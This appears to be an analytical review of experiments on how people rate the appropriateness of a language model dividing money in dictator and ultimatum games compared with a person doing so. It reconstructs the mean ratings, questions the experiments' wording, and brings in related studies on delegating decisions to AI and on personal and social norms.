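The raters in these experiments judged people who made their own decisions. Niszczota and Antoniou asked whether the ratings change when someone hands the decision to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people from a representative UK sample rated the eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. One group read about a person dividing the money, and the other about a language model dividing it.

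The raters were all spectators. Each received £0.75 and could earn another £0.50 by giving the most common answer for a randomly chosen split. The definition of "socially appropriate" and the awkward request to answer truthfully from one's own opinions both closely followed the 2013 wording.

They were also rather sceptical of the technology. In a questionnaire afterwards, 63% trusted language models less than they trusted humans to make accurate decisions, or didn't trust them at all, although 55% used AI at least a few days a week.

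### The two profiles

Niszczota and Antoniou plot the mean ratings in a graph and print the differences between the two groups, but they don't list the means. Readers can rebuild them from a regression in the supplementary materials. It starts from the mean rating of a person who gives nothing, which is −0.75, and lists what to add for each of the other splits. For a person who gives £4, the mean is

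−0.75 + 0.93 = 0.18.

For a language model that gives £4, there are two more terms. The first (−0.10) is the difference between the language model and the person when they give nothing, and the second (−0.11) is the extra difference at £4:

−0.75 + 0.93 − 0.10 − 0.11 = −0.03.

The same sums for all eleven splits produce these two profiles, in which rounding may put a mean off by 0.01 or so:

| Given to the recipient | Person | Language model | Difference |
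|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | −0.10 |
| £1 | −0.62 | −0.75 | −0.13 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 | −0.17 |
| £3 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| £7 | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| £9 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The first row of the published table of differences has a misprint. It lists the difference for giving nothing as −0.010, which can't be right because it lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of −0.152 to −0.049. The correct difference is almost certainly −0.100, which is about the middle of the interval and matches the regression. A reader who missed the error would think that raters hardly cared who kept all the money.

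The ratings of the person are all within 0.09 of those in the giving version of the 2013 experiment. The British sample therefore gave nearly the same ratings as American participants had more than a decade earlier, so an unusual comparison group is unlikely to explain the differences.

### What the tests found

Niszczota and Antoniou registered three hypotheses before the experiment, the first about whether the top-rated split would change. The equal split had the highest mean rating in both groups, and it still did when they resampled the participants thousands of times to see how much the result depended on who took part.

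The second hypothesis was about the ratings as a whole. They were lower for the language model (z = −10.37, p < 0.001) in a rank test that allows for each person having given eleven ratings. When the splits were tested individually, with a correction for making eleven comparisons, the model's ratings were significantly lower for every gift from £0 to £7. The differences for £8, £9 and £10 could easily be due to chance.

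The third was about whether the drop would be larger for splits that favour the dictator. Niszczota and Antoniou measured this with *Cliff's delta*. If one rating is drawn at random from each group, Cliff's delta is the chance that the language model's rating is the higher one, minus the chance that it is the lower. It was −0.163 for gifts of £0 to £4 and −0.047 for gifts of £6 to £10, a significant difference, so the drop was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. But this comparison leaves out the equal split, where the drop was about as large as for any other split.

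They also report more "disagreement" about selfish splits than about generous ones. Their measure compares the two groups' answers, so it shows where the language model made the most difference, not how much raters within a group disagreed. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2013 finding that raters disagree most about very generous gifts.

### Approval of the 6/4 split disappears

Niszczota and Antoniou define the social norm as the most acceptable action, so they conclude that delegating the decision does not shift it. They credit this definition to Krupka and Weber, but Krupka and Weber define a norm as the whole profile of appropriateness ratings. By Krupka and Weber's definition, the norm did change, and the change matters most at the 6/4 split.

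When a person keeps £6 and gives £4, the mean rating is 0.18, so raters on balance approve. When a language model does the same, the mean is −0.03. The margin of error around each mean is roughly 0.05 with groups of this size, so that approval clearly disappears for the model, but −0.03 is too close to zero to show that raters on balance disapprove.

For comparison, the rating of the 6/4 split fell from 0.14 to −0.09 in 2013 when the dictator had to take $1 from the recipient instead of giving $4. Having a language model divide the money lowered the rating of this split by about as much.

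An agent that always chose the top-rated split would divide the money equally, whether it used the ratings for a person or those for a language model. Whether the 6/4 split is rated positively or negatively matters only if the agent may consider other splits, as Ana's would if she wanted to keep as much as people will tolerate. The ratings for a person would support keeping £6 for her, but the ratings for a language model would not.

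The abstract also mentions "no shift in the modal response", but this is based on a test of which split had the highest mean rating, not of the modal rating of each split. The modal rating of 6/4 may well have changed here, because it differed between the giving and taking versions in 2013, and a mean of −0.03 lies between the means for those two versions.

### Who gets the other £6

All of this assumes that both groups rated the same division of money. The instructions make that doubtful.

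Raters in the first group read about an ordinary dictator game, in which Participant A receives £10, gives some of it to Participant B, and keeps the rest "for him or herself". Raters in the second group read that Participant A had delegated "a task" to a language model, after which Participant A plays no further part. The experimenter pairs the language model with Participant B. The model receives the £10 and may "keep" what it doesn't give away. The experimenter then pays "the LLM and Participant B". The first row of the table of splits reads "LLM A gets £10, Participant B gets £0".

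The raters never learn that the money goes to the person who delegated. Some probably assumed it, since language models don't have bank accounts. Others may have taken the words literally and pictured a machine keeping £5 that Participant B could have used. If Ana's agent keeps 6 of 10 units, Ana has 6 more units to spend, but these raters may have been judging a case in which nobody gets to spend what the model keeps.

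One of the attention checks had the same problem. Participants had to say who Participant A, "the decision-maker", had been. In the language-model group, Participant A was a human but the decision-maker was the language model, so either answer is defensible. A substantial share of participants failed one of the checks, which Niszczota and Antoniou attribute to an ambiguity they had introduced. They had planned to exclude anyone who failed either check, but excluded only those who got the amount of money wrong. Applying both exclusions hardly changes the results, with a Cliff's delta for the selfish splits of −0.161 instead of −0.163. The finding therefore doesn't depend on who passed the check, but a rater could pass it without knowing where the money went.

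The second experiment, on the ultimatum game, used different wording. Raters read that the language model acts "on behalf of" a participant, and they saw what that participant would receive. The game and the question also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the wording mattered in the first.

### Why the beneficiary might matter

People do treat machines differently depending on who gets the machine's money. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, went through the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine players and found that 132 of them told participants nothing about this. They then ran an experiment in which 899 Americans made repeated choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money. The partner was either a human or a machine, and the machine's earnings went to different places:

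| Partner | Who receives the partner's money | How often people shared |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 30% |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24% |
| Machine | The programmer | 24% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% |
| Machine | Participants not told | 14% |

Putting a machine between the two people reduced sharing a little, and removing the human beneficiary reduced it much more. Von Schenk and colleagues also cite a survey in which people rated how much machines need or want money. The average was 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans.

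In that experiment, people decided how much money to give a machine, whereas the UK raters judged a machine that divided the money. Still, people who see little point in giving money to a machine would probably find it odd for a machine to keep some.

People also differ in how they fill in missing information. Von Schenk and colleagues asked participants who hadn't been told where the machine's money went to guess, and 42% answered that nobody got it. Of 150 other people who read the same instructions without playing, only 18% thought so. The players had a motive to believe that their selfishness hurt no one, which spectators lack. Spectators may therefore be more likely to assume that a person gets the machine's money, unless the instructions lead them to think otherwise.

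### Objecting to the split or to the delegation

A language model that gives £4 may get a low rating because raters think a language model should give more. If so, Ana's agent can satisfy them by being more generous to Ben. But raters may instead dislike having a language model divide the money, whatever it gives. Then no division will fully satisfy them, and perhaps Ana should divide the money herself.

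Niszczota and Antoniou lean towards the first reading, writing that people frown on low offers from a language model and expect more equitable ones. That alone would not explain why the rating of the equal split fell by 0.20. When raters became harsher on every selfish split in the taking version of the 2013 game, they rated the equal split slightly higher than before.

The equal split's rating fell along with the ratings of the selfish splits, so the distance between them barely changed. Going from 5/5 to 6/4 lowers the rating by 0.60 for a person and 0.61 for a language model. Going from 5/5 to 10/0 lowers it by 1.53 for a person and 1.43 for a language model, though a rating of −0.75 doesn't leave much room to fall. Relative to an equal split, selfishness wasn't rated more strictly when a language model was responsible for it. The difference between a person and a language model is larger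 for generous splits. Going from 5/5 to giving everything away lowers the rating by 0.65 for a person but only 0.38 for a language model.

A dislike of delegation would explain why even the equal split's rating fell. On its own, however, it should lower all the ratings by a similar amount, but the drop shrinks as the gift grows, and by £8 there is no reliable difference. For this explanation to hold, something would have to offset the dislike when the language model gives a large amount.

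An objection to machines holding money fits the fading better, because the language model keeps less as it gives more away, and keeps nothing when it gives away all £10. Nearly twice as many raters gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when the language model did it as when a person did. But at most some of the raters thought that money is wasted on a machine. If all of them had, giving everything to Participant B should have been the top-rated choice, but it scored 0.20, far below the 0.58 for an equal split.

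The mean would fall by 0.20 if 30 in every 100 raters moved down one step on the scale, which would suggest mild and widespread unease. It would fall by the same amount if 10 in every 100 moved from "very appropriate" to "very inappropriate", which would suggest that a small group rejects the idea of a language model dividing the money. Niszczota and Antoniou have made their data available, so other researchers can check which it was.

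Raters may also have been less sure what others would answer about such an unfamiliar situation. More scattered answers would pull the mean ratings towards zero. This could explain part of the fall at 5/5, but not the lower ratings of gifts from £0 to £3, because those ratings moved further from zero.

Because of the bonus, some of the drop may also reflect raters' beliefs about other people's distrust of AI rather than their own distrust. This is still useful to Ana if Ben shares the belief, but it doesn't show that anyone would mind.

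### Evidence on delegation itself

Other experiments suggest that people may dislike the delegation itself. Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, let people delegate a task that affected someone else to a machine and asked impartial observers to judge the decision. People were reluctant to delegate, and observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither low trust in the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained this, so Gogoll and Uhl conclude that people are averse to the use of machines in such tasks.

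An observer might have good reason to be critical of someone who delegates a division of money to a language model. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, dictators with $10 to divide could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment take longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less. Tontrup and Sprigman interpret the delegation as a way of shifting some of the responsibility, though people who already meant to give little may have been keener to involve ChatGPT. Either way, a rater may suspect that someone who delegates the decision wants an excuse.

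*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant evidence. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five two-person games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players. Everyone knew that this player received the resulting money, so nobody could object that a machine was keeping it. People still made choices that left the players with less when ChatGPT decided for the other person. An index of these effects on payoffs was 0.65 when they faced ChatGPT and 0.69 with a human. Naming a beneficiary would therefore probably not remove all of the difference in the UK ratings.

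Dvorak and colleagues also varied whether the other player chose to delegate to ChatGPT or chance decided. People were about equally prosocial towards ChatGPT in both cases, which suggests that they reacted more to ChatGPT's involvement than to the other player's choice to delegate.

When asked directly, they didn't condemn that choice either, rating open delegation to ChatGPT 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral. These participants could delegate decisions themselves, and often did, so they had more reason to approve than a spectator has. They also received no bonus for matching others' answers to this question. Still, the result fits poorly with a general belief that delegation is wrong.

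The UK experiment does not separate delegation from the use of a machine, because the person in the comparison group decides for herself. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having people delegate a die-roll reporting task to either a human or an AI system. Misreporting the rolls earned the principal money at a charity's expense. Three hundred observers could pay to flag the principal's instructions, and flagging cancelled the gain. They flagged more often when the instructions were more unethical, but it made no difference whether a human or an AI system had received them.

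Observers in that study could see what the principal had asked for. The UK raters knew only that Participant A had delegated a task. If a language model gave Participant B nothing, they couldn't tell whether it had followed instructions or chosen this itself, and some may have assumed the worst.

### Conditions that would separate the explanations

A follow-up experiment could keep the two existing groups and add four more, all rating the same eleven splits:

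| Who divides the £10 | Who gets what is left | What the ratings would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that Participant A chose | Participant A | Whether raters objected to a machine keeping money |
| A human agent that Participant A chose | Participant A | Whether they object to any delegation, or only to machines |
| A language model assigned by chance | Participant A | Whether they blame Participant A for choosing to delegate |
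| A language model that Participant A chose | Nobody | Whether they object to waste |

The rating of the equal split, which was 0.78 for a person and 0.58 for a language model, would be especially informative. If the language model's rating rose to 0.78 once raters knew that Participant A gets the money, the original wording would explain the gap. If it stayed at 0.58 and a human agent's rating was about the same, raters would seem to dislike delegation of any kind. If it stayed at 0.58 but the human agent's was 0.78, they would be objecting to machines. Groups of nearly 600 people each, as in the original study, would be large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.10 in a single row.

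Before showing raters any split, researchers could also ask them how appropriate it is for Participant A to let a language model decide. Niszczota and Antoniou included a simple question of this kind at the end of their second experiment. If the question also stated Participant A's instructions, such as "divide it fairly", researchers could see whether raters still hold the delegation against her when they know what she wanted.

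No one seems to have run such an experiment or repeated the original one. In June 2026, the economics database IDEAS still listed only the January version of the paper by Niszczota and Antoniou.

The nearest comparison is *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026). Participants played a game in groups of four, and each player decided how many of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. One member of each group was a computer program, which the researchers described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. Afterwards, 236 participants rated how appropriate it is to contribute 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 tokens. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two descriptions.

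This doesn't contradict the UK result, because the participants rated contributions in general, not contributions by the AI. People can hold a machine to a different standard from the group as a whole. The sample was also much smaller, so Mutzner and colleagues would have had only about an even chance of detecting a gap in any one row, even if it had been as large, relative to the spread of the answers, as the average gap for selfish splits in the UK.

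## How people rate rejecting an offer when a language model makes or judges it

Ana's agent may also have to respond to a division that someone else proposes. If Ben offers her 2 of the 10 units, the agent could reject the offer, and then both Ana and Ben would get nothing. Niszczota and Antoniou studied such rejections in their second experiment, which used the ultimatum game and 1,505 raters from a representative US sample.

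The raters judged how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer from $0 to $10. They did not judge the offers themselves. Each rater read about one of three pairings:

- A person makes the offer and a person responds (499 raters).
- A person makes the offer and a language model responds (502 raters).
- A language model makes the offer and a person responds (504 raters).

No group read about two language models, so the experiment doesn't cover Ana's agent haggling with Ben's.

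The instructions made clear that the model acted for a participant, which those in the dictator experiment did not. One sentence still described the model as dividing money "between themselves and Participant B", but every row of the table listed what each participant would receive if the responder accepted.

### Mild approval and mild disapproval

These are the mean ratings, rebuilt from the regression and the published differences, so they may be off by 0.01 or so:

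| Offer to the responder | Person offers, person rejects | Person offers, model rejects | Model offers, person rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| $1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| $3 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| $4 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| $5 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| $6 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| $7 | −0.51 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| $8 | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.41 |
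| $9 | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| $10 | −0.58 | −0.59 | −0.41 |

In all three groups, raters on balance approved of rejecting $3 or less and disapproved of rejecting $5 or more, though both reactions were fairly mild. Rejecting $0 costs the responder nothing, yet it was rated only 0.48 even between two people. By comparison, the ratings of a person dividing £10 in the first experiment ranged from −0.75 to 0.78. Earlier research cited by Niszczota and Antoniou suggests that there is no clear norm for how a responder should behave, which may explain the mild ratings.

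### When the model judges the offer

Niszczota and Antoniou predicted that raters would give a language model less freedom than a person to reject offers, especially low ones. Across all eleven rows, the ratings for the model and the person did not differ significantly (z = −1.37, p = 0.171). Excluding people who gave the same answer to every row didn't change this. They conclude that people are not opposed to machines enforcing norms on their behalf.

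A non-significant result doesn't show that the two sets of ratings are equal, though. The model's ratings were lower for offers of $0 to $3 and slightly higher for most of the others, and these differences can offset each other in a test that pools all the rows. The difference was −0.106 for an offer of $0 (95% confidence interval −0.200 to −0.011) and −0.088 for $2 (−0.170 to −0.005), and neither interval includes zero.

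These intervals aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. With eleven rows, one or two could exclude zero by chance, and after correction neither difference is close to significant (p = 0.546 and p = 0.576). A separate test of whether the model's ratings fell more for low offers than for high ones also found no significant difference. So there is only weak evidence either way on whether raters object to a model rejecting low offers.

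To argue that two ratings are practically equal, researchers usually choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check whether the data rule out anything bigger. Suppose the limit is 0.1, which is the change if 15 in 100 raters move one step on the scale. The intervals stay within this limit for offers of $4 and of $7 or more, but not for offers of $0 to $3, which Ana's agent would be most likely to reject.

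With a looser limit of 0.2, every row passes, though the $0 row barely does. In the first experiment, the rating of an equal split also fell by about 0.2 when a language model made the split. Raters therefore probably mind a model rejecting offers less than they mind one dividing the money, although the two experiments also differed in country, wording and what people had to rate.

### When the model makes the offer

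Niszczota and Antoniou predicted that raters would find rejecting an offer more appropriate when a language model made it, again mainly for low offers. The ratings did rise overall (z = 5.00, p < 0.001), but after correction the increase was significant only for the five offers from $6 to $10, where it grew from 0.118 to 0.169.

The abstract summarises this by saying that it is "more appropriate" for a person to reject offers from machines, but for generous offers this means only that raters disapproved less. Rejecting an offer of $10 scored about −0.41 on average when the offer came from a model and −0.58 when it came from a person. Both scores are below −0.33, the value assigned to "somewhat inappropriate".

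Raters judged rejecting a low offer about the same whether a language model or a person made it. Rejecting $2 scored 0.28 when the offer came from a model and 0.32 when it came from a person. This is a bit surprising, because raters in the first experiment judged selfish splits more harshly when a model made them, and people who think worse of an offer might be more forgiving of someone who turns it down.

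### Whether the model was too generous

Niszczota and Antoniou think the result for high offers reflects a norm against being too generous with someone else's money. If a model offers $8, the person it acts for keeps only $2, and raters may consider that unfair to her. The norm would also explain why the difference grew with the size of the offer. Models could make such high offers in practice, since *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* reports that some language models offer more than half in the ultimatum game.

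Rejecting the offer doesn't help the principal. Participant A gets $2 if Participant B accepts $8 and nothing if Participant B rejects it, so a rater who felt sorry for Participant A should want Participant B to accept. At $10, Participant A gets nothing either way, and the only effect of rejecting the offer is that Participant B loses $10.

At least two other explanations are possible. One is that turning down a generous offer from a person may seem ungracious because the person meant to be kind, whereas a model's offer may not seem like a kindness, so refusing it wouldn't be rude. People would then rate rejecting a model's high offers as less inappropriate, but their ratings for low offers wouldn't change, which is roughly what happened.

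Raters may also have been less sure what others would answer. If one in five had answered at random, every mean would have shrunk towards zero by a fifth. Multiplying the ratings for two people by 0.8 gives 0.38 for an offer of $0, −0.29 for $5 and −0.46 for $10. The actual means for a model's offers were 0.39, −0.30 and −0.41, and no row differs by more than 0.08. But raters who read about a model rejecting offers faced an equally unfamiliar situation, and their ratings of high offers didn't shrink, which counts against this explanation.

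A better test would ask how appropriate the generous offer itself is, and would make clear whose money it is and whether Ana told the model to be generous. The first experiment asked about the division itself, and giving away all £10 was the only split that scored higher for a model than for a person. But those raters may not have realised that a person would lose the money. The claim that Ana's agent shouldn't be too generous to Ben is plausible, but these ratings are only indirect evidence for it.

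### What people do when a machine makes the offer

People hardly ever reject generous offers. In *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, 63 responders rejected 44.0% of the offers that gave them less than the proposer kept and 2.81% of the other offers. Experiments with machines have therefore mostly been about low offers, and their results conflict.

In the best-known study, *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to ten offers from human partners and ten from a computer, each dividing $10. The participants had met the ten partners beforehand, but the researchers had fixed all the offers in advance so that both sets were identical.

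Participants rejected 47% of the $2 offers and 61% of the $1 offers when they thought a person had made them. The rates for offers from a computer appear only in a graph, but the published test statistics imply they were about 16% and 34%. These differences are large, but the tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat each participant's two responses to the same offer as if they came from different people. Sanfey and colleagues suggest that unfair offers from people provoke a stronger emotional reaction than those from a computer.

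*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that if a participant had accepted the computer's offer, no human partner would have received the larger share. Rejecting the offer therefore could not deprive a partner of anything. Ana's agent is different because if Ben accepted a low offer from it, Ana would get more money than he would.

The ultimatum game in Dvorak and colleagues' study is closer to that situation, because ChatGPT acted for another participant who received the money. Responders stated the smallest amount out of 10 units that they would accept, once for offers from a human and once for offers from ChatGPT. The average was 4.12 for a human and 4.17 for ChatGPT (p = 0.027). Responders were therefore slightly more demanding towards the machine, whereas Sanfey's participants had been much less demanding. The difference is tiny, equivalent to 5 people in every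 100 raising their minimum by one unit, and was detectable only because about 1,900 people answered both questions.

*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) also found that people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a human. Participants played 21 rounds and reported more negative feelings after low offers from the AI. They were more likely to reject generous offers from a human than from an AI, which is the opposite of what the US ratings might suggest. Dvorak's method can't show whether people would reject generous offers, since someone who states a minimum of 4 automatically accepts 8.

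In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) found that people accepted low opening offers about as often from a machine that earned money for nobody as from a human. They had 78 people, mostly students in Osaka, bargain over 100 points with each other or with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. A responder who rejected the first offer could make a counteroffer, but the points lost value with each delay. Responders accepted 85.3% of opening offers below 50 points from humans and 86.0% of those from the model. The model almost always offered 40, so the result is only weak evidence about very low offers.

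In a third group, the model's earnings could count towards a participant's pay, and acceptance rose to 97.6%. Fu and colleagues think people were reluctant to take money from another person. But the researchers had told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have misunderstood and accepted because they hoped to receive the model's share themselves. *Ultimatum Bargaining*, an earlier paper by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, likewise found little difference between human and algorithmic opponents overall, but people were more willing to give up money when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

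### Why ratings and rejections may differ

These experiments don't necessarily contradict the US ratings. Responders choose between accepting and rejecting, but Niszczota and Antoniou collected ratings only for rejecting. In Krupka and Weber's formula, the choice depends on the money and on the difference between the ratings of the two actions.

To predict what responders will do, researchers would need ratings for accepting an offer as well as for rejecting it. Raters considered rejecting $2 about equally appropriate whether a person offered it (0.32) or a model did (0.28). Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had rated accepting $2 at 0.5 when a person offered it and 0.1 when a model did. Accepting would then be more appropriate than rejecting for the person's offer, but less appropriate for the model's. A responder who cared enough about appropriateness to give up $2 would accept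 the person's offer and reject the model's.

Responders also have feelings about an offer that spectators may not share. Sanfey and colleagues found more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, when people received unfair offers from humans than when they received them from a computer. A rater who only imagines Participant B receiving $1 is in a calmer position. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that offers from today's AI provoke emotions too. The negative feelings that Borthakur and colleagues recorded are better evidence of this than ratings of what is appropriate, which are a poor way to test it.

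Other evidence suggests that people judge machines less harshly. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments in which 2,425 people blamed an AI less than a human for dividing money unfairly. If people are both angrier at a machine's low offer and less inclined to blame anyone for it, small differences between experiments could determine which effect is stronger.

Repetition may also matter. The US raters judged a single offer between strangers. In a game of 21 rounds, a responder may reject a low offer because she hopes for a better one next time, and she may think rejecting is more or less likely to work on an AI than on a person. Niszczota and Antoniou mention this difference, and also that they measured norms rather than behaviour.

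Finally, the technology has changed since these experiments. The computer in the 2003 experiment was not acting for anyone, and few participants would have thought of it as making decisions. Dvorak and colleagues collected ChatGPT's decisions in early 2023. Neither experiment shows how Ben would respond to an agent that Ana had used for months and that he knew well.

### Machines that enforce or set rules

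People will turn down unfair offers even when they have nothing to gain or lose. In *Rejecting unfairness*, responders decided for themselves in some rounds and for a third party in others, and they rejected unfair offers about as often in both. Ana's agent would also be deciding for someone else, so raters may have applied the standard they would use for a human representative. The US experiment did not include a human representative for comparison.

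Even if raters accept a machine in this role, proposers may treat it differently. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people offered 4.81 out of 10 when another person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. They also said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated that the lower offers and higher minimums together would reduce each side's expected earnings by about 10%. Ana may therefore receive worse offers if she lets an agent respond for her.

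On the other hand, an agent that reliably rejects low offers could teach people to make better ones. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, using a mathematical model in which people imitate whoever earns more. In the model, AI responders that always refused unfair offers made fairness spread more than AI proposers that always offered half. This assumes that people tolerate such agents, and the ratings are meant to measure whether they do.

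In *AI versus humans as authority figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people follow a pointless rule when ChatGPT has set it. Each of their 977 US participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth $0.10 each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Following the rule cost $1.20, while breaking it carried no punishment and harmed nobody.

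The participants followed the rule about equally often whether they learned that it came from ChatGPT (64.3%) or from another person on the recruitment website (63.9%). With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a difference of about six percentage points, but it would have detected a general refusal to follow a rule from a machine. Participants in both groups also had similar beliefs about what others would do and what others thought one should do.

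This fits the finding that raters don't strongly object to a model rejecting offers, but the two situations have little in common beyond putting a machine in a position of authority. Participants who waited for the plus sign gave up only their own money, whereas a model that rejects Ben's offer takes money from both Ben and Ana. The researchers also displayed the rule on the screen, so some participants may have followed it because it was part of the experiment, regardless of who wrote it.

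Suri and colleagues found that how close participants felt to the rule setter mattered more than whether the rule came from a human or an AI. With both ChatGPT and the human, participants who felt closer to the rule setter had stronger beliefs that others would follow the rule and approve of doing so, and they were more willing to follow it if others did. The researchers did not assign people to feel close to ChatGPT, so closeness may not be the cause. The finding is still a reason to measure how raters feel about a particular agent instead of asking only about "an LLM".

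## Where rated norms differ from what people choose for themselves

What people rate as appropriate in the Krupka-Weber task need not be what they would do with their own money, or what they would tell an agent to do with it. Clara, the invented dictator from the start, thinks 5/5 is right but would keep 6 for herself, which she expects most people to let pass. Now suppose she has to enter a split in an agent's settings, and she enters 5/5. There are three gaps in her answers:

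- *Between the shared norm and her own view.* Clara is stricter than she believes other people are.
- *Between her own view and her conduct.* She keeps more than she thinks is right.
- *Between her conduct and her instructions.* She is more generous through the agent than in person.

Another person could differ in the opposite direction on any of these. The gaps can also cancel out. Clara's instruction and the top-rated split in a dictator game are both 5/5, but in her case the match is a coincidence. A researcher who compared only those two might conclude that ratings predict instructions.

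### People's own views and the shared norm

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, measured social and personal norms in the same people. In 2019, they had 250 participants in Cologne rate every option in four games online. In one block, participants judged the options by society's opinion and earned €0.30 for each answer that matched the most common one. In the other, they gave their own opinion, without a bonus. About four weeks later, they played the same games for money in a laboratory. They had not been told beforehand that they would play.

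Two of the games were the ordinary dictator game and the ultimatum game. In the third, a tax took 40% of whatever the dictator gave. In the fourth, an onlooker could pay to reduce a dictator's earnings.

A participant's two ratings of the same option differed in about half of all cases, from 48% in the punishment game to 56% in the game with the tax. Some of these differences may be noise, because the scale had six steps, a difference of one step counted, and people don't always answer the same question consistently. The participants' later choices are a better test of whether the two ratings measure different things.

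Bašić and Verrina added a term to Krupka and Weber's formula, so that the value of an action a is

u(a) = βπ(a) + γS(a) + δP(a).

Here π(a) is the money the person keeps, S(a) is how appropriate she believes society finds the action, and P(a) is how appropriate she finds it herself. In the dictator game, the estimated weights on these three terms were β = 0.727, γ = 0.734 and δ = 1.399. Raising an action from the bottom of the scale to the top was worth about €2.02 on society's rating (2γ/β) and €3.85 on the person's own (2δ/β). The estimates are too imprecise to show that people cared more about their own view, but both ratings clearly helped predict what they did.

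An example with two dictators shows what the extra term does. Each chooses between an equal split and keeping all €10, and both believe society rates the equal split 1 and keeping everything −1. One personally agrees with both ratings. The other also rates the equal split 1, but privately rates keeping everything −0.2.

| | Agrees with society | Privately more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Value of keeping the extra €5 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
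| Loss on society's rating | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Loss on own rating | 2.80 | 1.68 |
| Higher-valued choice | Equal split | Keeping everything |

Krupka-Weber ratings can't distinguish these two people, because both would give the same answers in the task.

About half of the participants knew when they made their choices that at the end they would have to stand up, say their first name and read out what they had chosen. In the dictator game, this raised the weight on society's rating from 0.80 to 2.06, while the weight on their own rating hardly changed (1.42 and 1.61). With those weights, the lenient dictator would split equally too.

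The audience effect is also some evidence that the two ratings aren't just imprecise measures of one attitude. If they were, both could still predict choices, but an audience should have raised the weights on both. However, the audience made no detectable difference in the ultimatum and punishment games.

If nobody but Ben will see how Ana's agent divides the money, her own view may be a better guide than society's to what she would have done. In private dictator games, a formula with only people's own ratings fitted their choices better than one with only society's (AIC 467.5 against 486.0, where lower is better). In public games, the formula with society's ratings fitted better (360.9 against 376.9).

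### Stricter or more lenient than society

It would be natural to expect people's own views to be the more self-serving ones. Bašić and Verrina collected both ratings for seven more games from another 160 people, and the average difference went in both directions:

| Options that earn the player more money | Games |
|---|---|
| People found them more acceptable than they thought society did | Ordinary dictator game; dictator game with a tax; punishment game; trust game; ultimatum game in which a computer sets the offer |
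| People found them less acceptable than they thought society did | Dictator game in which the dictator is entitled to the money; dictator game with a charity, with or without entitlement; die-roll game in which people can lie |
| No clear difference | Ultimatum game; public goods game |

The entitlement case matters most for a joint bonus. Suppose Ana did most of the work and has a good claim to most of the money. If she is like these participants, she thinks other people would let her keep more than she considers right. An agent that kept as much for her as others would tolerate would then keep more than she thinks it should.

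One rating is also easier to predict from the other in the dictator game, where their correlation was 0.72. The correlation was only 0.13 in the trust game, where one player sends money that grows before it reaches the other player, who then decides how much to return.

These studies measured personal norms but didn't try to change them. Human and Capraro (2020) tried to do so in *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms*. Participants received 13 units whatever they chose, so they couldn't choose selfishly. They could give two other people 13 units each, or give one 13 and the other 23.

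With neutral labels, 39% chose the equal division. When the researchers labelled the options "Fair" and "Unfair", which they treat as a nudge to the personal norm, 61% did. Adding a message that nine out of ten earlier participants considered the larger total morally right brought this down to about 45%. With the message and neutral labels, it was about 34%. (The last two figures follow from the published regressions.)

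Human and Capraro conclude that when the two norms conflict, some people follow their own and others follow the group's. But each person chose only once, so the figures would look the same if everyone gave some weight to both norms. Either way, the disagreement was between equality and a larger total, not between generosity and greed.

### People's own views and their conduct

Even someone whose view matches the norm may not act on it. Bašić and Verrina's participants quite often chose options they had rated low four weeks earlier, and money predicted their choices even after accounting for both ratings. This gap between ratings and choices usually points towards selfishness.

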